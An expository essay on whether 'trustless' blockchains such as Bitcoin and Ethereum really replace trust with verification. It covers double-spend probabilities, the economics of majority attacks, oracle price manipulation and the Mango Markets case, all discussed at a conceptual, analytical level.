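# "Trustless" blockchains as a test of replacing trust with verification

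## The promise of verification in place of trust

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose ledger, the record of who owns what, is kept on many computers at once with no bank in charge. This shared ledger is called a blockchain. Bitcoin, which began running in 2009, was the first cryptocurrency of this kind, and many others followed. Their builders wanted users to check for themselves what bank customers take on their bank's word, and called these systems "trustless". How far they succeeded also matters for artificial intelligence, because companies that develop it make claims about their systems that outsiders can rarely test, and some people hope cryptographic proof could replace trust there too.

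### Digital cash and its bookkeeper

Unlike a banknote, a digital coin is a piece of data, so its owner can copy it and pay two people with it, a fraud called double-spending. The usual remedy is a bookkeeper who sees every payment and refuses any attempt to spend the same coin again. Banks and card companies mostly do this well. But everyone who uses the money then depends on the bookkeeper, who could create coins for himself, freeze an account, reverse a payment or go bankrupt. Several electronic cash schemes preceded Bitcoin, including ecash and NetCash, but none became widely used. In *Blockchain Technology Overview*, an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) attribute Bitcoin's greater success partly to the fact that no single user controlled the cash.

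The case against relying on a trusted bookkeeper is older than Bitcoin. Engineers designing a security protocol, the rules by which computers exchange messages safely, often reach a problem they cannot solve with mathematics, and they assign it to a "trusted third party". In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2001) argued that this leaves the problem unsolved, because a party that could misbehave raises the risk of a breach and is therefore a security hole itself. Guarding against that risk requires staff, audits and lawyers, which do not get cheaper every year as computing does, so the third party ends up accounting for most of the system's cost and risk.

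Szabo had worked on a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and their owners. Verisign, the best known, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the security code itself cost users a few dollars. He contrasted this with SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers. Its designers could not stop an impostor from intervening when two machines first exchange keys, and they accepted that weakness rather than rely on a trusted third party. Szabo knew of no case in which an attacker had used it to violate an SSH user's privacy, but that is weak evidence that it had never happened.

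He did not think designers could eliminate third parties altogether. He reasoned that if trusted third parties are security holes, then all security protocols have holes, because none is entirely free of trust assumptions. He recommended that designers list every party the protocol depends on, write down what each must and must not do, estimate the cost and the risk, and then design the protocol to keep the total low. He expected that mathematics would sometimes replace an organisation outright, but would more often let a designer replace a complicated organisation with a simpler one.

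Money was an obvious place to apply the idea. Szabo began *Bit Gold*, his proposal for a digital currency, by complaining that the value of our money depends on trust in a third party, and he pointed to the inflations of the twentieth century. Gold was scarce without any issuer's guarantee, but assaying it for every purchase cost too much.

### What Nakamoto set out to do

In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, whose identity remains unknown, announced a working design for electronic cash. The announcement, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008), was a message to a mailing list of cryptographers and promised a system with "no trusted third party". The paper it announced, *Bitcoin*, begins with a practical complaint. Banks settle disputes between their customers, so they can never make a payment completely final. Merchants who might lose a payment later have to be wary of buyers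 and ask them for more information than the sale requires. The cost of settling disputes also rules out very small payments. Nakamoto wanted a payment system based on "cryptographic proof instead of trust", in which two strangers could deal directly and the seller could count on keeping the money.

A few months later, Nakamoto (2009) went further in *Bitcoin open source implementation of P2P currency*, calling trust the root problem with conventional currency. People must trust the central bank not to debase the money and commercial banks to hold it, and Nakamoto thought that both had abused that trust. Szabo makes a similar complaint in *Bit Gold*, but it is less clear whether Nakamoto got the idea from him. The Bitcoin paper does not cite Szabo, although the cryptographer Wei Dai told Nakamoto about Szabo's work, according to the introduction to Dai and Nakamoto's *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto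 2009 Bitcoin emails*.

### The parts of a blockchain

Bitcoin's design relies on two cryptographic tools that existed long before it. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. For the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who wrote down the hash of a contract last year can therefore check whether the text in front of her today is the same.

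A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever made it had the private key and that the message has not changed since. It does not show who that person was or whether they understood what they were signing.

Nakamoto defined a coin as a chain of digital signatures. Each owner passes the coin on by signing a statement that names the next owner's public key, and the recipient can check the whole chain back to the beginning. However, the recipient cannot see whether an earlier owner also signed the coin over to somebody else. Ruling that out requires knowing about every payment, and in older schemes only the bookkeeper did. Nakamoto proposed publishing every transaction and having the network agree on the order.

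The network groups transactions into blocks. Each block includes the hash of the block before it, and the sequence of blocks is the blockchain. Altering an old transaction changes the hash of its block, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next block and reveals the tampering. Adding a block in Bitcoin takes a large amount of computation, called proof of work, which makes it expensive to rewrite the later blocks to match. The computers in the network are called nodes, and a full node stores the chain and checks every transaction and block against the network's rules.

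Some later blockchains, most notably Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts. These programs hold assets and move them according to their code, which the computers that run the blockchain execute. For example, a smart contract might hold a deposit and release it on a fixed date. Smart contracts also let people issue tokens, which are units of an asset recorded on a blockchain. The contract records how many tokens each person owns and updates the record when an owner signs a transfer. A token can represent almost anything its issuer chooses, such as a vote on how a project is run or a claim on another asset.

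Stablecoins are tokens meant to keep a constant price, usually one US dollar. In the most common arrangement, a company issues them, promises to buy them back at a dollar each, and states that it holds enough cash and government bonds to do so. A full node can count the tokens but cannot verify the cash and bonds, because they are held outside the blockchain.

### From "trust, but verify" to "don't trust, verify"

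Bitcoin's supporters summarise Nakamoto's programme as "don't trust, verify". The slogan alters a rhyming Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*, "trust, but verify", which US President Ronald Reagan made famous in English. Reagan said it in both languages on 8 December 1987, when he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to scrap their medium-range nuclear missiles. Gorbachev replied, "You repeat that at every meeting" (UPI, 1987).

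It is uncertain who changed "trust, but verify" to "don't trust, verify". The Bitcoin Annotated's *Don't Trust, Verify*, a page on an anonymous website, credits the teacher and author Andreas Antonopoulos with spreading the new version but says that nobody has documented who coined it. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Trust, But Verify* (2018), the phrase was on T-shirts at a Bitcoin workshop in 2016. Neither source is very authoritative, and the phrase was probably in use before it appeared on the shirts.

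Reagan was referring to the treaty's provisions against cheating, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Historic Missile Treaty Signed*. Each government still depended on the other to keep its promise, and inspection gave them a fair chance of noticing a breach. The change of wording in the Bitcoin version matters because verification is supposed to make that dependence unnecessary.

In August 2015 Thomas Zander objected to this on the Bitcoin developers' mailing list, writing that it was destructive to think Bitcoin existed so that people need trust nobody but themselves. He thought the point was to trust everyone and keep them honest with an open ledger, which is close to Reagan's "trust, but verify". The developer Gregory Maxwell (2015), in *trust*, replied that the two sides disagreed only about the word "trust", which can mean either a well-founded expectation that someone will behave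 faithfully or blind reliance. On his account, a system is trustless if it gives users that expectation without blind reliance, even when some of the people they deal with are malicious.

Maxwell is right that the word has two meanings, and Szabo had noticed the same problem. Szabo endorsed a proposal to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to" in descriptions of protocols, so that a "trusted third party" becomes a party to whom the user is vulnerable. This substitution clarifies security designs, but it reverses the meaning of "I trust this armour because it has been well tested". Maxwell's reply settles less than he suggests, because he adds a proviso that the system's security properties must be "strong enough". People who argue about trustless systems mostly disagree about how strong those properties are and what they depend on.

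### Three claims in one word

The builders of "trustless" blockchains hoped to eliminate trust, in the sense of relying on someone who could let you down and whose actions you cannot check or compel. Verification means establishing a claim by running a check yourself instead of taking the claimant's word. It still depends on trust assumptions, which are things that must be true of people, hardware or software for a check to show what it appears to show. For instance, a user who checks a signature on her laptop assumes that the program reports the result correctly.

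The term "trustless" conflates three claims of very different strength: that users need no trust at all, that they don't need to trust any single party, and that they need less trust than before.

Nakamoto's language often suggests that Bitcoin needs no trust, and the Bitcoin paper's conclusion describes transactions "without relying on trust". Yet in the same paper, security depends on honest nodes having more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers. An ordinary user can neither compel those strangers to be honest nor check that they will stay honest, so the user is trusting them, even if that trust is spread over many people. A defender might answer that the user relies only on other people's self-interest, since Nakamoto argued that a powerful attacker should find it more profitable to follow the rules. Self-interest may well be a better thing to rely on than goodwill,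 but relying on it is still trust, so the strict claim that Bitcoin needs no trust is false on Nakamoto's own description.

A more defensible claim is that no single party must be trusted, which is closer to what the design delivers. Even so, an arrangement can spread trust for one purpose and concentrate it for another. Szabo's essay gives the example of a mix, which passes a message through a chain of relays so that outsiders cannot trace it. The sender's privacy survives if even one relay is honest, so she need not trust any particular relay with it, but she relies on every relay for delivery because a single failure can lose the message. Counting the parties can also mislead, because five people who must jointly approve a payment are not five separate safeguards if they all work for the same employer.

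Szabo's own claim was that less trust is needed than before. This can be true of a system that still requires plenty of trust. It is also the easiest claim to make vaguely, since it depends on what came before and on how one adds up trust in different people. A customer who moves her savings from a regulated bank to a smart contract stops relying on the bank's management and starts relying on whoever wrote the contract, and it is not obvious which requires less trust.

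Scholars of blockchains have divided along similar lines. Becker and Bodó (2021), in *Trust in blockchain-based systems*, describe one body of work that treats the technology as trust-free and another in which trust moves elsewhere, such as to software developers or the exchanges where people buy and sell coins. They also complain that many of these works never define trust precisely. Some of the disagreement is probably about which of the three claims is under discussion. Showing that Bitcoin users rely on programmers refutes the claim that they need no trust, but not the claim that they need less of it.

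### Why blockchains are a good test

If verification can replace trust, blockchains ought to show it, because their builders tried hard and paid for trying. Maxwell conceded that people willing to rely on a few trusted parties could build something much faster, more flexible and more reliable than Bitcoin. Bitcoin's developers turned that bargain down. Where trust turns up in Bitcoin anyway, indifference is a poor explanation. (The excuse is more plausible for some later projects, which took over the word "trustless" with less of the effort.)

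Attackers have also tried hard to break blockchains, because few other security designs have offered such a large standing reward for finding a flaw. A blockchain's code controls assets that people can sell, so anyone who finds a gap between what the checks cover and what users assume can steal those assets. Nakamoto wanted payments to be practically irreversible to protect sellers from fraud, but this also helps thieves keep what they steal.

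The failures are also unusually easy to study. On a public ledger, outsiders can follow stolen assets from one address to the next and can often read the code that the thief exploited. What happens inside a company that holds its customers' coins is less visible and tends to come out later, in court. This record is biased because thefts make news more readily than ten years of uneventful operation, so we cannot infer from a list of disasters how often the same arrangements worked.

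A ledger of coins is in one respect an easy case for verification, because whether a coin exists, whether its owner signed it away and whether he had already spent it depend only on the ledger. A computer with a copy can check all three. It cannot use the ledger to check the price of wheat, the contents of a vault or what data a company used to train an AI model.

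## What a blockchain node checks, and what the check assumes

Suppose Ana buys a used piano from Ben for 0.3 bitcoin. Ben has never met her, but he runs a full node, so he can check the payment himself instead of asking a bank to do it.

### One payment, step by step

A Bitcoin transaction lists earlier payments as its inputs and new payments as its outputs, rather than drawing on an account balance. Suppose Ana once received 0.5 bitcoin. Her wallet, the program that holds her private key, creates a transaction that spends all of it. Ben gets 0.3, Ana gets 0.1999 back as change, and whoever adds the transaction to the chain gets the remaining 0.0001 as a fee. Ana signs the transaction and sends it to the network.

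Ben's node checks the signature against the public key that controls the 0.5 bitcoin. It confirms in its own copy of the ledger that the earlier payment exists and that nobody has spent it. It also checks that the outputs do not exceed the inputs. If these checks pass, the node adds the transaction to a list of pending payments. Ben should keep the piano for now, since Ana may have signed a second transaction that sends the same 0.5 bitcoin elsewhere, and other nodes may have received that one first.

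Miners, who compete to add blocks, settle which transaction counts. A miner gathers pending transactions into a block, adds the hash of the previous block and an arbitrary number called a nonce, and hashes the result. The block is valid only if its hash falls below a target, which means the hash must start with a long run of zeros. Nobody knows a better method than trying one nonce after another. In *Trust at Scale*, the economist Eric Budish (2024) gives the example of a block from January 2024 whose hash began with 19 zeros. About one attempt in 75 billion trillion produces such a hash. The network adjusts the target roughly every two weeks so that a block arrives every ten minutes on average. Once a miner finds a valid block, Ben's node can check the work by computing a single hash.

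When a block with Ana's payment arrives, Ben's node repeats its tests for every transaction in the block and checks that no two spend the same coin. It also checks the pay of the miner who found the block, who may create a set number of new coins and keep the fees. That number started at 50 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It has been 3.125 since April 2024. The first period created 210,000 × 50 = 10.5 million coins, the second half as many, and so on, so the total can never exceed 21 million. If a miner claims more than allowed, Ben's node rejects the whole block, however much work went into it.

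Sometimes two miners find valid blocks at almost the same moment, and the chain briefly splits into two branches. Ben's node follows the branch that contains the most work, which is usually the longest, and switches if another branch overtakes it.

### What the checks leave open

If the software is correct, Ben now knows that the payment obeyed the rules, without having to trust any miner. Nakamoto pointed out that even an attacker with more computing power than everyone else combined could not create coins out of nothing or take coins that were never his, because honest nodes would reject blocks that broke the rules. Such an attacker could, however, take back money he recently spent.

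Ana could do this by mining in secret. She pays Ben on the public chain while building a private branch in which the same 0.5 bitcoin goes to another address she controls. Once Ben has delivered the piano, she publishes the private branch. If it contains more work than the public chain, Ben's node switches to it, as the rules require, and his payment disappears. Both branches are valid, so the node's checks give him no warning.

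Ben therefore relies on Nakamoto's assumption that honest miners hold most of the computing power. His node can measure how much work a chain contains but cannot identify who did it. He also needs a connection to at least one node that passes on the heaviest chain, because his node can only compare the branches it receives.

### How long to wait

Each new block makes Ana's task harder, and Nakamoto calculated by how much. Let q be Ana's share of the mining power and p = 1 − q the honest share. If q is smaller than p, the probability that she ever catches up from n blocks behind is (q/p)^n. This is the same as the chance that a gambler with unlimited credit, playing at bad odds, ever breaks even. If q equals or exceeds p, she is certain to catch up.

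Ben does not know how far behind Ana is, because he cannot see her private branch. While the honest miners add z blocks after the one with his payment, she finds λ = z × q/p blocks on average. Nakamoto treated the actual number, k, as following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. Weighting each possible k by its probability gives her overall chance of success:

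P = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to z) [λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!] × [1 − (q/p)^(z − k)]

If an attacker has a tenth of the mining power and the recipient waits for five blocks, λ is about 0.56. There is a 57% chance that the attacker has found no blocks by then and must make up all five, which she manages once in 59,049 attempts. Including the cases where she has already found some blocks, her overall chance of catching up is about 0.0009. If she has three tenths of the mining power (q = 0.3) and the wait is the same, λ is about 2.1, so she is typically only three blocks behind, and her chance is about 0.18.

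Nakamoto simplified by assuming that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. In reality that time varies at random, which raises the two results to about 0.0018 and 0.20. The formula is somewhat optimistic, but the pattern is the same. By Nakamoto's formula, Ben would have to wait for 5 blocks to get the risk below 0.1% against an attacker with 10% of the power, 24 blocks (four hours) against one with 30%, and 340 blocks (more than two days) against one with 45%. If the attacker has a majority of the power, no wait is long enough to get the risk below 0.1%.

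### What an honest majority costs

The formula takes q as given, but anyone may join Bitcoin's network, so an attacker can acquire a larger share of its computing power if it pays. Budish thinks Nakamoto mistakenly borrowed an idea of security from earlier research on computers under common control. A company that keeps copies of a database on several servers needs to know how likely it is that too many will fail at once. In a network open to anonymous strangers, security depends on whether someone would profit from deliberately acquiring a majority.

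Budish's argument starts from free entry. Let R be the miners' total income per block. If mining is profitable, more people mine, until the miners together spend about R on each block. An attacker needs A times their computing power, where A is greater than 1, for as long as the honest miners would take to find t blocks. This costs him about A × t × R. If he stands to gain V, the attack is unprofitable only if

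R > V / (A × t)

The left side is what users must keep paying, through fees and new coins that dilute the old ones. The right side depends on what an attacker could gain once. If that possible gain grows a thousandfold, the payment must too. In the published article, Budish (2025) calls this form of trust ingenious but "deeply economically limited".

In his base case, Budish assumes that recipients wait an hour before handing over goods and that the attacker spreads his payments over another hour. The cheapest attack then uses 59% of the total mining power for about 14 blocks, which makes A × t equal to 20. Miners must therefore earn at least a twentieth of V per block. Protecting the network against a theft of $1 billion would require paying miners $50 million every ten minutes, or about $2.6 trillion a year.

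Bitcoin's miners earned far less than that. Budish puts their recent income at about $250,000 a block, which by the same arithmetic would make an attack cost only $5 million. The attacker would also collect the rewards for the blocks in his own branch, which under ideal conditions would cover his whole cost. Yet nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin by July 2024, the date of Budish's draft, so something besides the running cost of mining must also protect it.

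Budish's explanation is specialised hardware. Since 2013 most mining has used chips with almost no other use, and he estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers together would supply about 0.05% of Bitcoin's computing power. An attacker would need roughly as many mining machines as the network already has, worth about $12.5 billion, and the machines would lose their value if the attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Counting that loss makes security about 2,500 times cheaper, so a payment of around $20,000 a block would deter a billion-dollar theft. This fits Bitcoin's history much better. But the deterrent works only if a successful attack would ruin the currency for honest holders too, and it would not deter somebody who wanted to ruin it. An attacker could profit from that ruin through Bitcoin futures, contracts that let people bet on a fall in the price. Traders on cryptocurrency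 exchanges held about $24 billion of them in April 2024.

Some critics of Budish accept the condition and try to make it cheaper to meet. If the waiting period and the attacker's spending together took a week instead of two hours, the cost of guarding against a $1 billion theft would drop to about $48 billion a year, but few shops would wait that long. Larger blocks would spread the cost over more payments but might also let an attacker steal more. Other critics answer that banks are expensive too, because they have market power. Budish agrees that this is the right comparison but puts the cost of trust in American finance at no more than 0.1% of the money that changes hands. Courts and police deter many thefts without acting on each one, so their cost does not rise in proportion to the sums they protect.

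Other replies rely on people to undo the attack. Users and developers could agree to ignore an attacker's branch and restart from the honest one, or the victims could go to court. Budish accepts that either might work but objects that the system would then depend on the kind of trust it was meant to avoid. A defender could fairly reply that needing a court after a rare disaster is better than needing a bank for every payment, which defends the claim that Bitcoin reduces the need for trust. Budish's trillion-dollar figures are for a hypothetical future in which the global financial system relies on blockchains without help from the law, so they are not a prediction that Bitcoin will fail at its present size.

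### When the majority was dishonest

Attackers have overpowered smaller networks. The best-known victim is Ethereum Classic, which separated from Ethereum in 2016 after a dispute over a theft. Budish compiled these figures from press reports:

| Date of attack | Reported theft | Blocks replaced | Mining time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 | about 30 minutes |
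| 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 | about 13 hours |
| 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 | about 15 hours |
| 29 August 2020 | unknown | 7,000 | about 25 hours |

In the August attacks, even a seller who had waited for a thousand blocks could have lost his payment. His full node would not have protected him, because under its rules it had to accept the heavier branch.

Ethereum Classic was an easy target because it shared its mining method with Ethereum, which was far larger. An attacker with a modest part of Ethereum's mining hardware could outpace Ethereum Classic's miners and then return to mining Ethereum, so he would lose little if the smaller coin's value collapsed. It didn't collapse. The coins were worth $860 million in total the day before the first August attack and $760 million the day before the third. Bitcoin's price might react very differently from that of one small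 coin, but this is a reason to doubt that an attack always destroys the currency and the attacker's investment with it. In November 2020 Ethereum Classic changed its mining method, partly to make it harder for Ethereum miners to switch over.

### Voting with coins instead of computers

Ethereum replaced mining with proof of stake in 2022. Participants called validators lock up some of their coins and vote on blocks in proportion to the amount. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the locked coins have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both became final, each would have signatures from validators with at least two thirds of the locked coins, so validators with at least one third must have signed both. Their signatures are proof of cheating that any node can check, and the protocol can destroy the cheaters' coins, a penalty called slashing.

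This addresses part of Budish's complaint, since an attacker can lose his capital even if the currency survives. The penalty works only if messages cross the network within a known time, because otherwise cheats could withdraw their coins before anyone reports them. An attacker with two thirds of the stake can also block his own punishment, because he controls which blocks become final. According to Ethereum's documentation, the remaining defence is for people to coordinate on a different chain.

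Validators with more than a third of the stake can also stop blocks from becoming final by staying silent. The protocol cannot distinguish sabotage from a broken internet connection, so it penalises silence slowly. Budish calculates that an attacker could halt Ethereum for a day at a cost of 0.09% of the honest validators' stake, and for a week at a cost of 4.68%. So a node that checks a proof-of-stake chain still depends on how large stakeholders behave.

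### How many people make up the majority

Nakamoto described mining as "one-CPU-one-vote" and expected ordinary computers to do it. Today most miners join a pool, a group that combines its computing power and shares the rewards, because a small miner working alone could wait years to find a block. The pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into a block and which branch of the chain the members extend. Members can leave an operator who cheats, but they may not discover the cheating until after the attack.

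Budish cites evidence that Bitcoin mining is concentrated. Bappy, Cheon and Islam (2025), in *Centralized Trust in Decentralized Systems*, likewise describe mining power and coin holdings as increasingly concentrated among large pools, institutional investors and exchanges. This matters even when no single operator has close to half the mining power. By Nakamoto's calculations, a recipient who wants to keep the risk below 0.1% needs to wait for 11 blocks against a pool with 20% of the mining power, and 15 against one with 25%. If the two pools secretly cooperate, they have 45%, and the recipient needs to wait for 340. A recipient who knows each pool's share still cannot work out a safe wait without knowing which operators might collude, and the blockchain does not record that.

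Proof of stake has a similar problem. Many owners hand their coins to an exchange or a staking service, which runs the validators for them. A company that ran just over a third of all validators could by itself stop Ethereum from finalising blocks, even if the coins belonged to a million customers.

### Who runs the checks

Ben ran a full node, but most users don't. Nakamoto foresaw this and described a lighter method. A light wallet downloads only the block headers, which are short summaries that include the proof of work. Each is about 80 bytes, so Bitcoin's headers add up to 4.2 megabytes a year. To check a payment, the wallet uses the block's Merkle tree, which is built by hashing the transactions in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single hash remains. The header contains this final hash. The wallet can confirm that a transaction is in the block by recomputing the final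 hash from the transaction and a few of the intermediate hashes, then comparing the result with the header.

A light wallet has no copy of the ledger, so it cannot check whether the coins in a transaction existed or whether somebody had already spent them. It infers that the transaction is valid because miners built on the block that contains it. A dishonest majority of miners can only reverse or hold back payments against a full node, but it can also fool a light wallet with made-up transactions, as Nakamoto acknowledged.

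Many wallets for phones and web browsers check even less. They query a hosted node provider, a company that runs full nodes and returns the results. If Ana's wallet displays a balance of 0.5, that figure usually comes from the provider. The provider cannot spend her coins as long as her private key stays on her device. But it could report a payment that never happened, hide one that did, refuse to pass on her transactions, or record which addresses she looks up. She could catch some of these by checking with a second provider, but only if the two were independent.

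About nine years after Bitcoin's creation, Haseeb Qureshi, in *Why Bitcoin is not trustless*, put the number of Bitcoin full nodes at 10,000. He concluded that users without one are trusting whichever node they connect to. The number is old, and such counts tend to miss nodes that do not accept incoming connections. It is also a poor measure of how many people check their payments, since one person may run several nodes and one company's node may serve many customers. But even several times as many nodes would be very few for a currency used around the world.

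People's reasons for not checking seem to be more than technical. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 13 people involved with blockchains and analysed more than 3,000 Reddit discussions about cryptocurrency. They found that users looked for central parties to rely on, such as established exchanges and well-known development teams, because they wanted somebody to be accountable and did not want sole responsibility for their keys. This preference was strongest among newer and less technical users. The interview sample is small, and people who discuss cryptocurrency on Reddit are not typical of everyone who owns it, so the study is better evidence of why people might not check than of how many people check.

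Users who run no node can still benefit from those who do. Nakamoto expected businesses that receive frequent payments to run their own nodes. If miners began to create extra coins, those businesses would reject the blocks, and the miners would be left with coins they could not easily sell. A light-wallet user trusts other people to check the blocks, but she can install the software and check them herself at any time, which a bank customer cannot do. This option is worth less if hardly anyone uses it, because a handful of companies would then decide which chain everyone else sees.

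### What has held up

Bitcoin's supply rule has held up well, even though miners have a motive to break it. Their reward has halved four times, from 50 new coins per block to 3.125, and each time they could have made more by still paying themselves the old amount, if other people's nodes had accepted it. The known breaches came from bugs in the software that applies the rule, not from miners overpowering it. Nodes that run correct software can enforce the limit without knowing or trusting any miners.

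The signatures have an even better record. Budish lists 23 large attacks on cryptocurrency businesses and projects between 2011 and 2023, most of them worth more than $100 million. He attributes them to causes such as flawed code, stolen private keys, manipulated prices and captured votes. He reports no case in which a thief broke the mathematics of a signature scheme, though the cause of three attacks is unknown. This record doesn't prove that the schemes are unbreakable, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the ones in common use. So far, though, thieves have found it much easier to steal a private key than to forge a signature without one, and a full node will accept a payment signed with a stolen key.

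## How facts from outside reach a blockchain

Ben's node checked Ana's payment for the piano using only the ledger, but many smart contracts need facts from outside it. A lending contract, for example, lends stablecoins to anyone who deposits other coins as collateral, and sells the collateral if its value falls too close to the size of the loan. It therefore needs the collateral's current price. A contract that takes bets on a football match needs the score, and one that pays for goods on arrival needs confirmation that they arrived.

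### Why somebody has to report

A contract cannot look up a price on a website, because every node runs the contract's code and all of them must get the same result. Suppose a contract sells Ana's collateral if the price drops below $2,000. One node might fetch a price of $2,001 while another, a second later, fetches $1,999. The first would record that Ana still owns her collateral, the second would record that it had been sold, and the network would split. A node that joined a year later and replayed the history might find that the website had closed. *Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) gives this need for repeatability as the reason smart contracts can read only what is already on the blockchain.

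Somebody therefore has to put the price on the chain by sending a signed transaction that contains it. A service that does this is called an oracle. Every node then reads the same price, and anyone can verify which key signed the transaction and which block contains it. Those checks would pass even if the price were wrong. Bitcoin's developers saw this problem early. Some of them described bringing in outside data as "cheating", according to *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), an article in *Frontiers in Blockchain*.

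Miners and validators must get the rest of the network to accept their blocks, but nobody votes on whether an oracle's report is true before a contract acts on it. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, calls this a privilege to bypass consensus and describes two ways it can go wrong. An honest oracle may pass on false data from its source, or an oracle may alter or fail to deliver correct data. This dependence on reports that the blockchain cannot verify is called the oracle problem. It arises even when one blockchain needs to react to events on another.

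Physical goods make the problem harder. Caldarelli studied a dairy cooperative in northern Italy that tried to help customers recognise counterfeits of its cheese by adding a QR code linked to production records on a blockchain. The blockchain made those records hard to change later, but the cooperative supplied them and had little reason to record anything embarrassing. The blockchain also couldn't show that a code was attached to the right cheese. To address these problems, the project recorded only products that an independent certifier of regional foods had approved. That may well be sensible, but customers who rely on it are trusting the certifier.

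### A price taken from a market on the chain

A smart contract can avoid relying on an outside reporter by using a price that already exists on the blockchain. Some smart contracts work as automatic exchanges, holding a pool of two assets and letting anyone swap one for the other. In a common design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every swap. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, Ethereum's coin) and $2 million in stablecoins. The product is 2 billion, and the quoted price is the ratio, $2,000 per ETH. A lending contract can read this price directly, and every node will get the same one.

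The price accurately reflects what is in the pool, but a large trade can move it. Ignoring fees, an attacker could proceed as follows:

1. He pays $2 million into the pool, which now holds $4 million. To keep the product at 2 billion, the pool must end up with 500 ETH, so he receives the other 500.
2. The quoted price is now $4 million divided by 500, or $8,000, although ETH still costs $2,000 everywhere else.
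3. He deposits his 500 ETH with a lending contract that reads the pool's price. The contract values them at $4 million and lends 75% of that, so he borrows $3 million.
4. He never repays the loan. Having spent $2 million and received $3 million, he keeps $1 million.

The lender is left with coins worth $1 million at the real price, so it has lost $2 million. The attacker gets half of this. The other half goes to traders who notice the pool's high price and sell it 500 ETH for $2 million, which restores the original balance. The attacker could take the traders' share too if he bought another 500 ETH elsewhere for $1 million, used those as collateral, and sold the first 500 back to the pool for $2 million.

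The attack also works on a smaller scale. Let Y be the dollars in the pool at the start, D the amount the attacker pays in, and L the share of the collateral's value that the contract lends. In the first version of the attack, his profit is

D × [L × (1 + D/Y) − 1]

When L is 0.75, this is positive if D exceeds a third of Y, or about $667,000 here. A larger pool requires a larger outlay, but the attacker doesn't need to own the money. Some contracts offer flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the whole transaction is cancelled, so the lender of the flash loan risks very little. The attacker can borrow his $2 million this way, carry out all the steps, and repay it from the $3 million before any other trader can react.

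Instead of trusting a reporter, users of such a lending contract have to assume that nobody will find it profitable to distort the market. Whether it is profitable depends on how much money is in the pool and how much is available to borrow, and both can change from day to day.

### The median of several reporters

Other contracts rely on a group of reporters. Each one collects prices from exchanges, signs a figure and submits it. The contract takes the median, the middle figure when they are sorted by size. If five reporters submit $1,990, $1,995, $2,000, $2,005 and $8,000, the median is $2,000, and the false report does no harm. Two liars out of five cannot push the median outside the range of the honest reports, but three can set it to whatever they like. Chainlink, a widely known oracle network, pays competing operators to supply data and uses reputation to encourage accuracy.

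Users must therefore assume that most of the reporters are honest and act independently. Orisi, an early oracle project for Bitcoin, used several reporters so that no single one could manipulate the result. As *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* points out, the reporters could still collude, and because they were anonymous, one person could pose as several. Using well-known companies as reporters makes such impersonation harder, but users then depend on those companies and on whoever selected them.

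The reporters' sources also need to be independent. Five honest reporters who all consult the same exchange provide only that exchange's price. In November 2020 the stablecoin dai briefly traded well above a dollar on Coinbase, the exchange whose price the lending platform Compound used. Borrowers who owed dai then appeared to owe too much relative to their collateral, so Compound's contracts allowed others to seize and sell it.

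Some oracle designers have concentrated on getting data from its source to the contract intact. Oraclize, an early service, used cryptographic proofs and a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a chip that runs code in isolation) to show that nobody had altered the data on the way. Another project, API3, lets the original data provider publish to the blockchain without a middleman. Both approaches help with Caldarelli's second kind of failure, in which the oracle corrupts good data, but not with a source that is wrong or dishonest.

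### Mango Markets

Even if every reporter is honest and quotes every source correctly, someone may have manipulated the price itself. Mango Markets was a lending and trading platform run by smart contracts, with its own thinly traded token, MNGO. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts there to sell himself a large number of MNGO futures, contracts whose value follows the token's price. He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges from which Mango's oracle took its prices. The price rose more than tenfold in less than an hour, and one of his accounts showed a large gain. He used that gain as collateral to borrow about $110 million in cryptocurrency that belonged to other users, and did not repay the loans. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved.

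Eisenberg maintained that this was a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions in May 2025 and acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so another trial on them remained possible.

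Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the charge required a false statement and he found none. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button committed anyone to repay. The platform also measured the value of the collateral automatically, so in his view Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

The judge did not accept that an action is lawful just because the code permits it. According to *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, he assessed the alleged manipulation on other exchanges by its effect on the broader market, and considered what Mango's software allowed irrelevant to that question.

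Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal. In a brief filed in December 2025, they argued that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also described the platform as ordinary software controlled by people who could change or pause it and had done so in response to Eisenberg's trades.

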